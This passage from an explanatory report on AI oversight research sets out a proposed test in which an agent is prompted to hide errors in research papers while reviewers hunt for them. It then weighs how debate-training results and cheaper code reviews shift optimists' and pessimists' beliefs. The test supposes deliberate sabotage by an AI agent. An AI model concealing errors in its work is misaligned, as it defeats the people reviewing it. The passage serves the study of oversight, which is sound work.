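In the last test, which Bowkis and colleagues also propose, one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team looks for them with AI help. The reviewers shouldn't know how many papers contain errors, and some should contain none, because otherwise the reviewers could appear successful by flagging every paper. Finding the errors would be reassuring about clumsy sabotage, but much less about mistakes that training has made hard to see.

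### Why some results move only one side

If debate training works on mathematics, that might move an optimist more than a pessimist, even if both start out 50% confident that oversight will be good enough for delegation. The optimist might have given this result a 90% chance if oversight will be good enough and a 60% chance if it won't, so success raises the optimist's confidence to 60%. The pessimist might have put those chances at 95% and 90%, because oversight that works on mathematics could still fail on fuzzy tasks. Success then raises the pessimist's confidence to only 51%.

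The pessimist does respond to evidence, since with the same invented numbers, a failure on mathematics would have lowered their belief to 33%. Arcadia Alignment explains the asymmetry between success and failure by arguing that if debate training can't help on verifiable tasks, it almost certainly won't help on fuzzy ones. So Google DeepMind's experiment was worth running even though its success couldn't persuade people who doubt that debate training helps on fuzzy tasks.

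Cheaper code reviews would also move mainly one side. Shlegeris would see them as direct progress on the central problem. Collman wants to know whether developers will recognise when their method stops working, which cheaper reviews wouldn't show.

Shah and Collman also disagree about how much a success would tempt developers to take more risks. Shah argued that safety work in many other fields lowered risk without much thought about this effect, and he doubted that the people who put seat belts in cars had considered it for long. Collman agreed about other fields but argued that AI is different, because developers can build it without understanding it and may not recover from a single failure. Experiments on oversight can't resolve this disagreement because it is about how developers will respond to a good result.
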